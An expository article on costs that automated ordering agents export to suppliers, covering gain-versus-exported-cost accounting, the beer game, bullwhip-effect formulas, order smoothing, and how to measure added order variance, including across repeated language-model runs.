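# Costs that automated decision agents shift onto other parties in multi-party systems

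## Local scores, exported costs and the supply chain as a test case

Many companies let software decide how much stock to order and when, and usually judge it by its effect on their own accounts. A wholesaler, for example, might hand its weekly orders to a new AI agent. After some months, the wholesaler holds less stock, its inventory cost is down, and customers rarely have to wait, so the project team reports a success. Over the same months, the manufacturer's overtime bill has risen because the agent orders heavily one week and almost nothing the next. The manufacturer pays for extra shifts in the heavy weeks and for idle staff in the light ones. The wholesaler's report leaves out these costs because they appear in the manufacturer's accounts.

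Comparing the manufacturer's loss with the wholesaler's gain requires a few definitions and a little accounting.

### Gain, exported cost and net benefit

A decision agent here is software that chooses actions, such as order quantities, for one party. It may be a large language model with a prompt or a policy trained on simulated demand. The wholesaler's inventory cost is a local metric, meaning a score computed only from the accounts of the party that deploys the agent. To say that this cost has fallen, the wholesaler needs to compare the agent with a reference policy, which is a rule or a person that makes the same decisions with the same demand, delivery times and trading partners. System cost is the sum of the costs of all parties in the chain.

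The accounting then runs:

G = own cost under the reference policy − own cost under the agent

E = the sum, over all other parties, of (cost under the agent − cost under the reference policy)

Net benefit = G − E

G is the deploying party's own gain and E is the cost exported to everyone else, so the net benefit, G − E, is the fall in system cost. All costs are expected costs, averaged over many runs, because demand is random and a language model may place different orders when it faces the same demand twice. If a company publishes only G, that figure equals the fall in system cost only when E is zero.

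E depends quite strongly on the reference policy. In an invented example, the wholesaler's costs are 80 a week under the agent and the manufacturer's are 165. The table compares this agent with three policies the wholesaler might have used instead.

| Reference policy | Wholesaler's cost | Manufacturer's cost | G | E | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human planner | 100 | 150 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
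| Rule that keeps orders steady | 90 | 120 | 10 | 45 | −35 |
| Old spreadsheet that orders in large batches | 110 | 190 | 30 | −25 | 55 |

The agent behaves identically in every row. Compared with the planner, it exports a cost but still leaves the chain slightly better off. Compared with the steady rule, it does real damage. With the spreadsheet as the reference, E is negative, so the manufacturer gains too. G is positive throughout, so the wholesaler cannot tell from its own score which row describes its situation. An exported cost therefore means very little without its reference policy, because a bad enough predecessor can make the figure look good.

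E also doesn't determine who is to blame for the difference it measures between two runs. A manufacturer with flexible shifts would lose less from the same orders than one without, and some would say that the less flexible manufacturer is partly responsible for its own loss. The calculation only requires that the agent be the one thing that differs between the runs at the start.

### Externalities, and costs that merely move

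In economics, an externality is an effect of a decision on someone who had no part in it, where the decider neither pays nor is paid for that effect. An example is smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. Exported cost is a slightly wider idea. It counts the rise in the manufacturer's costs whether or not the manufacturer later recovers the money, and the buyer may well bear part of that rise through prices or contracts. The part that is not passed back to the buyer is an externality in the strict sense. A negative E is a benefit to others for which the buyer is not paid.

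Some exported costs existed before the agent and have only moved from one firm to another. If the agent times its orders so that pallets wait in the manufacturer's warehouse instead of the wholesaler's, and storage costs the same in both places, then G equals E and net benefit is zero. Overtime, however, is a new cost, because the manufacturer pays more for labor to make the same number of units. Unless the wholesaler saves at least as much, the chain as a whole is poorer.

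Real cases mix the two, and G and E alone can't fully separate them. When G is 20 and E is 15, the wholesaler may have saved on stock while the manufacturer paid for labour, so no single cost has moved from one firm to the other. Comparing G and E does show whether the total cost rose. If E exceeds G, the agent has added cost to the chain. If E is positive but smaller than G, the chain has gained, but the manufacturer is paying for part of the wholesaler's gain, which is a problem of fairness more than of waste. The result also depends on who counts as a party. Supply chain ledgers usually include only firms. A ledger that included households would show part of an overtime premium as a transfer, because the premium is a cost to the manufacturer and income to its workers.

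### Stock, delay and the order-up-to policy

A supply chain is a convenient test case because one firm's decisions reach the next through orders, which are easy to count. A tier is one stage of the chain, such as retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory, and upstream means towards the factory. Lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. A backlog is the quantity that customers have ordered and are still waiting for. Many shoppers do not wait, and these lost sales require different mathematics. Safety stock is the extra stock a firm holds in case demand exceeds the forecast or a delivery comes late.

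Lead time complicates ordering. A retailer that wants 1,000 units a week from a supplier six weeks away must have 6,000 units on order at any moment, and a buyer who looks only at the shelf will keep reordering goods that are already on their way. The standard remedy is to track the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order minus backlog. Under an order-up-to policy, the retailer sets a target for that position and each period orders enough to return to it. If the target is 30 cases and the retailer has 12 on the shelf, 14 on order and no backlog, its position is 26, so it orders 4.

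While the target stays fixed, each order equals the previous period's demand, so orders vary exactly as much as demand does, and the supplier receives the customers' buying pattern one period late. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) lists the conditions under which this fixed-target rule is the best one: the buyer does not use past demand for forecasting, supply is unlimited with a fixed lead time, placing an order carries no fixed charge, and the purchase price never changes. If any of these conditions fails, orders can vary more than demand, as the next section explains.

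The order-up-to policy is "best" in the sense that it minimises the cost of holding stock and of backlog when changing the order quantity costs nothing. It stops being optimal once the objective includes capacity costs, such as overtime, as Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, an encyclopedic survey of the field. If the capacity belongs to the supplier, though, the buyer's accounts contain no capacity cost, and the policy can remain optimal for the buyer's local metric while being wrong for the chain. A decision agent that learned to minimise that metric perfectly would adopt the same policy, even if nobody programmed it to harm the supplier.

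### The beer game

As early as 1924, economists wrote about swings in demand that grow on their way to producers. Modern study began in the 1950s with Jay Forrester of MIT, who looked into why General Electric had trouble keeping its production of household appliances steady. He worked through the problem by hand in a notebook, one line per week, with columns for employees, production rate, backlog and inventory. Production swung even when he held market demand constant. The exercise became a classroom game, first about appliances and then about beer, and the beer game is now the most familiar experimental setting in the field.

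John Sterman, also of MIT, set out the rules in detail in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that *Management Science* published two years later. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each simulated week, every player receives any shipment that has arrived, fills the incoming order as far as stock allows, and records the rest as backlog. The only decision each player makes is how many cases to order from the next tier upstream or, for the factory, how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The other players see the orders of the tier directly below them, a week late, and players may not talk to each other.

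Orders going up the chain and beer coming down it both take time to arrive. Sterman gives the delay as three weeks in one passage and at least four in another, and it lengthens when the supplier has run out. Only the factory has a constant delay, and it can brew any amount.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's inventory, four in each shipping and production delay, and customers buying four a week. The only disturbance comes in week five, when customer purchases rise to eight cases a week and stay there until the end. Sterman told players the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that they wouldn't manage their stock in anticipation of the end.

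Players are usually charged $0.50 per week for each case in stock and $1.00 per week for each case of backlog, meaning a case they owe but haven't shipped. A team's score is the sum of these charges over all four tiers and all weeks, and the lowest total wins. In Sterman's sessions, each player put a dollar into a kitty, and the winning team took it all.

These rules suit the accounting above well. The game keeps a ledger for every tier, so an experimenter can replace one player with a decision agent, leave the other three unchanged, and measure both G and E. The game also shows that players can export costs without having selfish goals. They share one objective, so nobody has a motive to push costs onto teammates, but they still do so because each can act only on local information.

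The ledgers show which party bears a cost, but another party may have caused it. MIT News described a session with managers from a multinational firm in which one wholesaler's backlog grew from 1 case to 70 over ten weeks. At a dollar a case, the backlog cost $299 over that period, while the best possible score for a whole team over the whole game is $200. The manager playing the wholesaler thought that the distributor and the factory had failed to send him enough beer. He may have been right, but Nelson Repenning, who ran the session, warned the players that it was easy to invent plausible stories about teammates and that most of them are wrong. A reference policy makes it possible to rerun the game with one decision-maker changed, which is a better guide to the cause than asking the person with the backlog.

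The beer game charges only for stock and backlog, which is a limitation when applying it to the wholesaler and manufacturer in the opening example. A factory that brews 32 cases one week and none the next pays nothing for the change, because its capacity is unlimited and the rules don't include overtime or idle time. An agent could badly disrupt the factory's work schedule, and the score would include only the surplus beer and late deliveries. The score measures system cost as the game defines it, and it probably understates what erratic orders would cost a real producer.

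### From mistaken players to rational ones

Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. Their 44 players were a mix of students and executives. Customer demand changed once, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. The average team cost was ten times the benchmark.

That benchmark is a reference policy. The true optimum was too complex to calculate, so Sterman took an ordering rule with four adjustable parameters, gave it the same limited information as the players, and searched by simulation for the settings with the lowest total cost. He also fitted the rule to each player's decisions and simulated the game with the fitted rules. Their costs were about 5 per cent lower than the players' because the fitted rules left out the players' week-to-week noise. An agent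 therefore looks slightly better when compared with human players than when compared with the rule those players were roughly following.

Sterman attributed the poor results to error, since most players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Lee and his colleagues, who popularised the name "bullwhip effect" for the growth of order variance from one tier to the next one upstream, disagreed at least in part. Every firm in their models optimises, and the variance still grows. They accept from their own experience of the game that players do overlook outstanding orders, but they argue that sensible reactions to uncertain demand could produce much the same pattern. Training managers makes sense if error is the cause, but if the cause is rational ordering, the remedy is to change the information and arrangements between firms.

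They list manufacturer costs well beyond the beer game's two charges: unplanned purchases of raw material, excess capacity, overtime, extra warehousing and premium freight. They cite trade estimates that put the excess at 12.5 to 25 per cent of costs. Those estimates come from a consultancy's 1993 report and combine every source of distortion, so they are of little use for estimating the costs that any single buyer shifts onto others.

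Later experiments partly supported Sterman. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the usual operational causes from the game and told all players the distribution of demand, and the bullwhip effect persisted. So either mistakes or rational ordering alone can produce the effect.

Decision agents may well avoid the human errors. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of language models beat student teams by a wide margin on total cost, though their orders were unstable in many configurations. But the 1997 models already assume an agent that makes no mistakes by its owner's accounts, and in those models the supplier still receives orders that swing more than demand.

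## How an ordering rule passes variance to suppliers

A retailer with a fixed order-up-to target passes customer demand on to its supplier unchanged, but many retailers don't keep the target fixed. They set it at a set number of weeks of forecast sales, and revise both the forecast and the target when new sales figures come in. Each revision to the target increases or reduces the next order, so the orders the supplier receives combine customer demand with the changes in the target.

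### One week under a moving target

Suppose a retailer has sold a steady 10 cases a week for some time. At the end of each week, it averages its last five weeks of sales and sets its target inventory position at twice that average, with no other safety stock. At the start of week 6, the target and the actual inventory position are both 20 cases.

That week customers buy 15 cases, which brings the inventory position down to 5. The five-week average goes up from 10 to 11, and this raises the target from 20 to 22. The retailer therefore orders 17 cases. Fifteen of them replace what it sold and the other two come from the change in the target. The same sum holds for any order-up-to policy:

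order = latest demand + change in target

In week 7 customers buy only 5 cases, and after that they buy 10 a week again.

| Week | Sales | Five-week average | Target | Change in target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 11 | 22 | +2 | 17 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 | 20 | −2 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
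| 11 | 10 | 9 | 18 | −2 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 20 | +2 | 12 |

Sales ranged from 5 to 15 cases a week and orders from 3 to 17. Orders also changed in weeks 11 and 12, even though customers had been buying exactly 10 cases a week for about a month. This happened because the busy week 6 dropped out of the average in week 11 and the quiet week 7 in week 12. Over the eight weeks, sales and orders both totaled 80 cases, so the supplier sold as much as it would have with a fixed target, but less evenly.

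The usual measure of this is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of the orders a tier places divided by the variance of the demand it receives. In the table, the squared deviations from 10 add to 50 for sales and 106 for orders, which gives a ratio of 2.12.

### The general result

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how forecasting and lead times combine, and the same researchers set out the derivation in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. If demand is independent from one period to the next, the retailer averages the last p periods, and the lead time is L, then:

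bullwhip ratio ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The derivation is short. Each period, the latest demand enters the average and the demand from p periods earlier leaves it. The average moves by 1/p of the difference between the two, and the target, which is L times the average, moves by L/p of it. So:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier

The two demands are independent, so the variance of the order is the demand variance times (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which expands to the expression above. With L = 2 and p = 5, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.4, and the ratio is 1.96 + 0.16 = 2.12. The weekly table gives exactly this ratio because the two unusual weeks and their later effects on orders all fall in different weeks.

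The result is a lower bound because many retailers also keep a safety stock based on their recent forecast errors, and re-estimating those errors every period moves the target a little more. The bound is exact when the target is a plain multiple of the forecast, as in the table. In other cases, it stayed close to the true value in simulations by Chen and colleagues. The result also assumes that the retailer can return goods free of charge, because a sharp fall in demand can make the calculated order negative. This assumption is unrealistic, but the simulations suggest it makes little difference.

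Sources count lead times differently. In the formula above, a retailer orders at the end of period t and receives the goods at the start of period t + L. With L = 2, an order from the end of week 6 arrives at the start of week 8, so the goods are in transit for only one full week. L includes an extra period because the retailer can't order again until the next review. Lee and colleagues count only the delay and add the review period separately. Using L = 1 in the formula for a one-week delivery gives a ratio of 1.48 instead of 2.12.

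Only the ratio of L to p matters in the formula, so a retailer whose lead time doubles must double the number of periods it averages to keep its orders equally steady. A common way of setting safety stock increases order variance further. Some firms with a three-week lead time hold four weeks of forecast demand, and Chen and colleagues had worked with a large American retailer that used a policy of this kind. The extra week acts like extra lead time. With a five-week average, it raises the ratio of order variance to demand variance from 2.92 to 3.88.

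The choice of forecasting method also affects order variance, even when the forecasts are equally accurate. Exponential smoothing is a running average that gives recent demand more weight. Chen and colleagues tuned it to have the same forecast error as a moving average and found that it always produced more variable orders. For L = 2 and p = 5, their formulas give an order variance of 2.87 times demand variance, compared with 2.12 times for the moving average. With normally distributed demand, the retailer's inventory cost is the same under both methods, because the forecast affects stock only through its error. A company comparing two forecasting agents on accuracy or inventory cost would therefore see no difference, although the one using exponential smoothing passes about a third more variance to the supplier.

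### From one tier to the next

The supplier also has suppliers and may well use the same kind of rule. If only the retailer sees what customers buy, the wholesaler has to forecast from the retailer's orders. In week 6 of the example, the wholesaler receives an order for 17 cases, 7 above normal. It raises its own target by two-fifths of 7, or 2.8, so it orders 19.8 cases. Each tier multiplies the excess it receives by 1.4, so when customers buy 15 cases, the factory, fourth in line, makes 29.2.

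If every tier can see customer demand and forecasts from it, all four averages rise by one case. Each tier then adds 2 cases to the order it receives, and the factory makes 23. The factory still overreacts because every tier has a target to refill, but no tier bases its forecast on another tier's forecast.

In the first case, the variance bounds multiply across tiers. In the second, the formula applies once, to the total lead time. The table compares order variance with customer demand variance when L = 2 at every tier and p = 5.

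| Orders placed by | Only the retailer sees customer demand (lower bound) | Every tier sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.20 | 9.32 |

The left column understates the increase in variance. An exact calculation for the wholesaler gives 5.12 rather than 4.49, because the wholesaler also reacts to the echoes in the retailer's orders. The right column, which assumes shared demand, grows increasingly fast because the formula contains the square of the total lead time, though still much more slowly than it would by multiplication. Petropoulos and colleagues describe this growth as linear, which is incorrect.

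Amplification on this scale occurs in practice. For one British dairy product, Petropoulos and colleagues report that production orders had 7.68 times the variance of the grocery retailer's demand. They note that the effect can disappear from company-level figures that cover many months because swings in different products and weeks cancel out, but a factory still has to staff each of those weeks.

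Looking only one tier upstream may miss some of the cost an agent exports. An agent that orders for a retailer can disturb the factory more than it disturbs the wholesaler, even though the retailer never deals with the factory.

### Four reasons why a careful buyer amplifies demand

So far, the retailer has gained nothing by updating its forecast. If demand is independent with a mean of 10, the five-week average changes only because of noise. With L = 2, the variance of the retailer's inventory is 2.8 times that of demand, compared with 2 times if it fixed the forecast at 10. Both firms would be better off without the updating, and the retailer's only reason for it is that it doesn't know the mean.

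Lee and colleagues studied cases where the buyer does gain. They relaxed the four conditions for a fixed target one at a time, and each relaxation gave one cause of the bullwhip effect.

**Updating forecasts when demand persists.** Suppose half of any deviation from normal demand carries over into the next period. High sales this week are then evidence of high sales next week, and a buyer who ignores them will run short. In the model of Lee and colleagues, with a delay of one period (L = 2 in the notation above), the buyer's cheapest policy is to order the latest demand plus three-quarters of its change since the previous period. This policy gives a bullwhip ratio of 2.31, compared with about 2.1 for the cruder five-period average. The better forecast saves the buyer money but passes slightly more variance to the supplier.

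A fixed charge per order or per truck gives buyers a reason to order less often, in larger batches. How much this harms the supplier depends heavily on when the different buyers order. Suppose ten retailers each sell an average of 10 cases a day, with a variance of 25, and order every five days. If two of them order each day, the supplier's daily orders have a variance of 250, the same as total customer demand. If each retailer's ordering day falls at random, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a variance of 4,250. If all ten order on the same day, it gives 40,250, or 161 times the variance of demand. Each retailer's own costs are the same in all three cases.

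When a supplier's price goes up and down, the retailer's best policy is to set two stock targets, one for each price. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the retailer restocks to 100 units at the low price but only to 30 at the high one, so after a discount it orders nothing for several periods. Disney and Lambrecht (2008), in *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains*, describe how Campbell Soup's factory faced wild swings in demand because retailers bought ahead, even though people ate soup at a fairly steady rate. The supplier is partly responsible for the costs shifted onto it in this way, since it chose to offer the discount.

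If a supplier rations scarce goods in proportion to orders, each buyer has a reason to order more than it needs.

Lead time, which some writers add as a fifth cause, works more like a multiplier, because with a fixed target and independent demand a longer lead time adds nothing to the variance of orders. A longer lead time also doesn't always raise the bullwhip ratio. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that if high demand in one period tends to bring low demand in the next, the ratio can rise and fall as the lead time alternates between odd and even numbers of periods.

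### Which of these a software agent can reproduce

In principle, an agent can reproduce all four, because each is a good response to conditions that buyers face. Whether it does depends largely on its inputs and its score. If the score includes a delivery charge, ordering in batches will improve the score. An agent that sees the supplier's price calendar can time purchases around discounts at least as diligently as a busy human buyer.

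Software can synchronise batched orders from firms that have never communicated with each other. Lee and colleagues reported in 1997 that many assembly plants ran planning software on a monthly cycle and issued their orders at almost the same time, and that some manufacturers received more than 70 per cent of a month's orders in its last week. If many companies now bought the same ordering agent and left it on its default schedule, their orders could bunch together in the same way. A trial at one company would miss this, because that company's orders would look much the same whether or not other companies used the agent.

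Experiments with language models so far provide little evidence about most of these causes, because many of the experiments use the beer game. That game has no delivery charge, no price changes and only one customer per supplier, so the only causes left are forecast updating and plain error.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, also removed the rational reason for updating. They put language models in all four roles and drew customer demand independently each week from the whole numbers 0 to 8, using a distribution that the agents knew. Each agent had to minimise its own holding and backlog cost over 20 weeks. If every agent had kept a fixed target, the bullwhip ratio would have been 1. Instead, orders became more variable along the chain with all four models, including the two with stronger reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. The median variance of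 orders was between about 12 and 23, depending on the model, compared with 6.7 for customer demand.

So these agents amplified demand even though none of the four rational causes was present. Part of the variance may come from the agents' own inconsistency, which Long and colleagues also observed. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that software avoids human mistakes and leaves only the rational causes. The problem is also not limited to language models. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning, with each stage's profit as the reward, and those agents amplified orders too. A simple rule that tracked recent demand showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect in the same game.

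When Jiang and colleagues let the agents see stock and backlog at the other tiers, median order variance fell for every model, by 10 to 41 per cent. The direction of this change fits the theory, but Chen and colleagues' result concerns sharing information about customer demand, whose distribution these agents already knew.

Long and colleagues describe an agent that tries to place a huge order after running out of stock, which looks like the fourth cause. But the agent has no rival buyers to outbid in the beer game, so the order is closer to an overreaction than to a strategy.

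### Correcting only part of the gap

An ordering rule can also make orders steadier than demand. The simplest way is order smoothing, in which the buyer orders the average demand plus a fraction f of the remaining gap between the inventory position and its target. When f = 1, this is the ordinary order-up-to policy, which closes the whole gap at once.

Suppose average demand is 10 cases a week, the buyer knows this, and customers buy 15 one week. With f = 1 the buyer orders 15. With f = 0.5 it orders 12.5, then 11.25 the week after, then 10.6, and so on. The supplier makes the same five extra cases but spreads them over several weeks. In the meantime the buyer has less stock than it would like.

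Disney and Lambrecht give formulas for both effects when demand is independent and its mean is known. To derive them, let x be the gap after this period's demand, measured so that x is zero when an order of exactly average size is right. The buyer orders the mean plus f·x, which leaves a gap of (1 − f)·x. Next period's demand then adds its own deviation from the mean. In terms of orders, this becomes:

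new order = (1 − f) × previous order + f × latest demand

The latest demand is independent of the previous order. If orders have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V must therefore satisfy V = (1 − f)²V + f² × demand variance. Solving for V gives:

order variance / demand variance = f² / (1 − (1 − f)²) = f / (2 − f)

For inventory, let T be the number of full periods that goods spend on their way, so that T = L − 1 in the earlier notation. Everything on order today will have arrived T + 1 periods from now, and nothing that the buyer orders later will have. Inventory at that point, counting backlog as negative stock, equals today's position after ordering minus the demand of T + 1 periods. That demand contributes 1 + T times the demand variance. The position after ordering varies too, because the buyer left a gap of (1 − f)·x, and x has a variance of 1/(1 − (1 − f)²) times that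 of demand. Adding the two parts gives:

inventory variance / demand variance = 1 + T + (1 − f)² / (1 − (1 − f)²)

The table shows some of Disney and Lambrecht's results for T = 2, with an average demand of 500 units and a standard deviation of 100. The last column gives the safety stock the buyer needs to supply 99.5 per cent of demand straight from stock.

| f | Order variance / demand variance | Inventory variance / demand variance | Safety stock, in periods of demand |
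|---|---|---|---|
| 1.667 | 5.000 | 3.800 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.622 |
| 0.618 | 0.447 | 3.171 | 0.643 |
| 0.333 | 0.200 | 3.800 | 0.717 |
| 0.167 | 0.091 | 5.273 | 0.875 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 12.256 | 1.446 |

Lowering f from 1 to 0.618 removes more than half of the order variance and raises the standard deviation of inventory by less than 3 per cent. Lowering it to 0.167 removes about nine-tenths of the order variance but requires extra safety stock equal to a quarter of a period's demand. With very heavy smoothing, at f = 0.05, the buyer needs more than twice the original safety stock. When the lead time T is longer, smoothing increases safety stock by a smaller proportion, because T raises the inventory variance for every f while the smoothing term stays the same.

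### What a score based on inventory prefers

In the inventory formula, the smoothing term is zero at f = 1 and positive for every other stable value of f. A score based only on the buyer's inventory is therefore best at f = 1, regardless of the supplier's costs.

Suppose a wholesaler's planner corrects about a third of the gap each week, perhaps only out of caution, and is then replaced by an agent that corrects all of it. With T = 2, inventory variance falls from 3.8 to 3 times the variance of demand. If inventory cost is proportional to the standard deviation, as in Disney and Lambrecht's model, the wholesaler saves about 11 per cent of that cost. However, the variance of the manufacturer's incoming orders rises to five times its previous level.

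The score also doesn't distinguish a rule that makes small corrections from one that makes large ones. Correcting a third of the gap and correcting five-thirds of it give the same inventory variance, but the second produces 25 times as much order variance. If a trained agent settled on the second rule, its owner couldn't tell from the stock figures.

All this assumes independent demand with a known mean. Only about 16 per cent of the 1,798 products in a European retailer's dataset cited by Petropoulos and colleagues had independent demand. For other demand patterns, the best f for inventory can be above or below 1. Disney and Lambrecht show that with some kinds of persistent demand, a buyer who forecasts by exponential smoothing does best by over-correcting, which worsens the conflict with the supplier. With other kinds, moderate smoothing reduces the variance of both inventory and orders,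 so the conflict disappears over that range.

Unreliable deliveries can have a similar effect. If lead times vary at random and past delays are a fair guide to future ones, smoothing orders leads to lower inventory costs than the ordinary order-up-to policy, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, and also gives the supplier steadier orders. An agent trained on realistic delivery data might therefore learn to smooth without any instruction to consider the supplier. Training in a simulator where every delivery takes exactly two weeks would not give it this incentive.

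## Measuring the order variance that an agent adds

The bullwhip ratio doesn't measure how much of the variance in orders comes from an agent, and two analysts can easily calculate different ratios from the same order records. Both limits matter if the manufacturer in the opening example complains that the wholesaler's agent orders erratically, because calculating this ratio is the natural way to check the complaint.

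Studies may use different formulas to measure the added variance. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models as inventory managers, divides the standard deviation of orders by that of demand, so a score of 3 corresponds to a variance ratio of 9. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) subtracts demand variance from order variance, which gives a better idea of how much disturbance reaches the supplier. If demand variance is 1 and order variance is 5, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 4. If the variances are 1,000 and 2,000, the ratio is only 2 but the difference is 1,000.

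Along a chain, the differences add up and the ratios multiply, as long as each tier's demand consists of exactly the orders from the tier below. However, suppliers usually serve several chains at once, which makes it hard to isolate one chain's demand. *Measuring the bullwhip effect in the supply chain* (Fransoo and Wouters, 2000) lists this among the practical problems of measurement, along with incomplete data and aggregation.

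### Weeks, products and seasons

The retailer in the previous section, which set its target from a five-week average, had a bullwhip ratio of 2.12 in weekly data. The ratio is also 2.12 for four-week totals of its sales and orders, but it drops to 1.43 for 13-week totals and 1.11 for annual totals. It is lower over these longer periods because the extra order after a busy week and the matching cut five weeks later are more often in the same total, where they cancel out.

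The variance added by batching disappears sooner as orders are totalled over longer periods. If an agent buys four weeks' supply every fourth week, the supplier receives one large order and then none for three weeks, but the four-week totals are as steady as demand.

Ma, Huo and Duan (2024), in *Effects of time aggregation, product aggregation, and seasonality in measuring bullwhip ratio*, explain this by splitting variance into the average variance within each block of time, such as a month, and the variance of the block averages. A ratio based on monthly averages leaves out the variance within each month. Chen and Lee (2012), in *Bullwhip Effect Measurement and Its Implications*, also conclude that measuring over long periods can mask the bullwhip effect at the level where firms make their decisions. The sensible time unit for judging an agent is probably the one in which the supplier sets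 its shifts, even if the buyer reports its own results monthly.

Pooling products can also hide variance in orders. Suppose a wholesaler sells 10 cases a week of each of two beers, and orders 20 cases of one in odd weeks and 20 of the other in even weeks. Its total order is 20 cases every week. If the brewery makes both beers on one line with the same staff, the total is the right figure for judging its workload. If each beer has its own line, each line stands idle every other week, and the total doesn't show it. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* (2015) used weekly data on individual products and found that pooling over products, locations and time masked the bullwhip effect.

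Seasonality can reverse the result. A toy shop's demand might have a variance of 400, made up of 300 from the Christmas peak and 100 from irregular changes. The shop buys much of its Christmas stock early, which spreads the peak, but it overreacts to the irregular changes. Its orders have a seasonal variance of 100 and an irregular variance of 200. The bullwhip ratio is 0.75 with the season included and 2 without it.

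*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of material flowing into American industries with the variance of their sales. Wholesale industries amplified demand variability, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. Highly seasonal industries tended to smooth demand, while less seasonal ones tended to amplify its variability. According to Bray and Mendelson, 61 of the study's 75 industries showed a bullwhip effect with seasonality removed, but only 39 did with it included.

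Industry totals also pool firms, so one firm's heavy month can cancel out another's light one. Bray and Mendelson therefore studied 4,689 public American companies individually, using quarterly data from 1974 to 2008. About two-thirds of them amplified demand. On average, order variance was 15.8 per cent higher than demand variance with seasonality included and 19.6 per cent higher without it. Companies differed so much that only 24 per cent had an excess between half and twice the average. An industry average is therefore a poor baseline for an agent at one company. Nor is a ratio of order variance to demand variance above 1 evidence that the agent added variance, since the company's ratio may well have been above 1 before the agent was introduced.

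Whether to include seasonal variation depends on what the supplier can foresee. A manufacturer can hire in advance for Christmas, but not for an agent's sudden large order. Bray and Mendelson sorted the variance by how early the company could have foreseen each change in demand. Changes visible less than a quarter ahead accounted for 51 per cent of the amplification, and changes visible more than three quarters ahead for 30 per cent. They expect the short-notice part to cost suppliers more, because it forces suppliers to produce in a hurry. An evaluation could report the variance both with and without seasonality, since the figure without it better reflects the changes that suppliers can't foresee.

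### Orders, shipments and flat demand

Company records often contain deliveries but not the orders behind them. Suppose an agent orders 30 cases from a supplier that has 18, and orders nothing the following week. The supplier ships 18 cases the first week and the other 12 the next, so the shipments look fairly even although the orders were 30 and 0. The industry figures above use material flows, whereas Lee and colleagues defined the bullwhip effect by comparing orders with sales.

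Chen, Luo and Shang (2017), in *Measuring the bullwhip effect*, trace the gap between measurements based on orders and those based on shipments to four factors: the stocking level, the lead time, the correlation in demand and the supplier's service level. Orders are the safer record for judging an agent, because when an agent orders more than the supplier has, the shortage can make shipments look steady.

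The bullwhip ratio is also undefined when demand doesn't vary, because its denominator is zero. Long and colleagues count any variation in orders as a bullwhip effect in that case, which detects the effect but doesn't measure its size. The beer game comes close to this case because demand changes only once, from 4 cases a week to 8 in week 5. Demand variance is 2.15 over 25 weeks and 1.18 over 50 weeks, and it is zero if the analyst starts counting in week 5. So the length of the game alone can change an agent's ratio. The standard deviation of orders, in cases per week, doesn't require dividing by demand variance.

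### Variance across repeated runs

A single order record also can't show whether the agent would place the same orders again. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so an agent may order 8 cases in one run and 14 in another with the same prompt and customers. Long and colleagues measure this by running the same game many times with identical demand and calculating the variance, across runs, of each tier's order in each week. This is the decision variance. They then form two ratios:

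tier ratio = decision variance of a tier in a week / decision variance of the next tier downstream in the same week

week ratio = decision variance of a tier in one week / decision variance of the same tier in the week before

They call growth in decision variance across tiers or across weeks "agent bullwhip", so a tier ratio or a week ratio above 1 is a sign of it. Multiplying the tier ratios gives the growth along the chain. The product has to start from the retailer's decision variance because customer demand is the same in every run, so its variance across runs is zero.

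Decision variance measures how much an agent's orders differ between runs, whereas ordinary order variance measures how much they differ between weeks within a run. An agent that alternates between 5 and 15 cases in the same way in every run has no decision variance, but its orders have a variance of 25 from week to week. Another agent might order 8 cases every week in half its runs and 12 every week in the other half. Its decision variance is 4, although its supplier would get steady orders in any single run. A supplier experiences only one run, so its work schedule depends on the variation between weeks. Decision variance indicates how well a trial of the agent can predict the orders the supplier will receive.

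A tier ratio can be above 1 even when the upstream agent is perfectly consistent. Suppose a wholesaler follows the five-week-average rule exactly and supplies a retailer run by a language model. If the retailer's random deviations are independent from week to week, the wholesaler's orders will have 2.12 times the retailer's decision variance. All of the variance in the wholesaler's orders comes from reacting to different retailer orders in different runs.

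The week ratio has a similar limitation. After a few weeks, the runs differ in stock, backlog and goods on the way, so the agents no longer face the same situation. To isolate an agent's inconsistency, an experimenter would need to present the agent with exactly the same situation many times.

### Separating demand from decisions

If customer demand also differs between runs, order variance has two sources, and Long and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance. Take all the runs on one demand path, meaning one particular sequence of customer purchases, and calculate the average order and the variance around it. Then do the same for every other path. For any tier and week:

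order variance = variance of the path averages + average of the variances within each path

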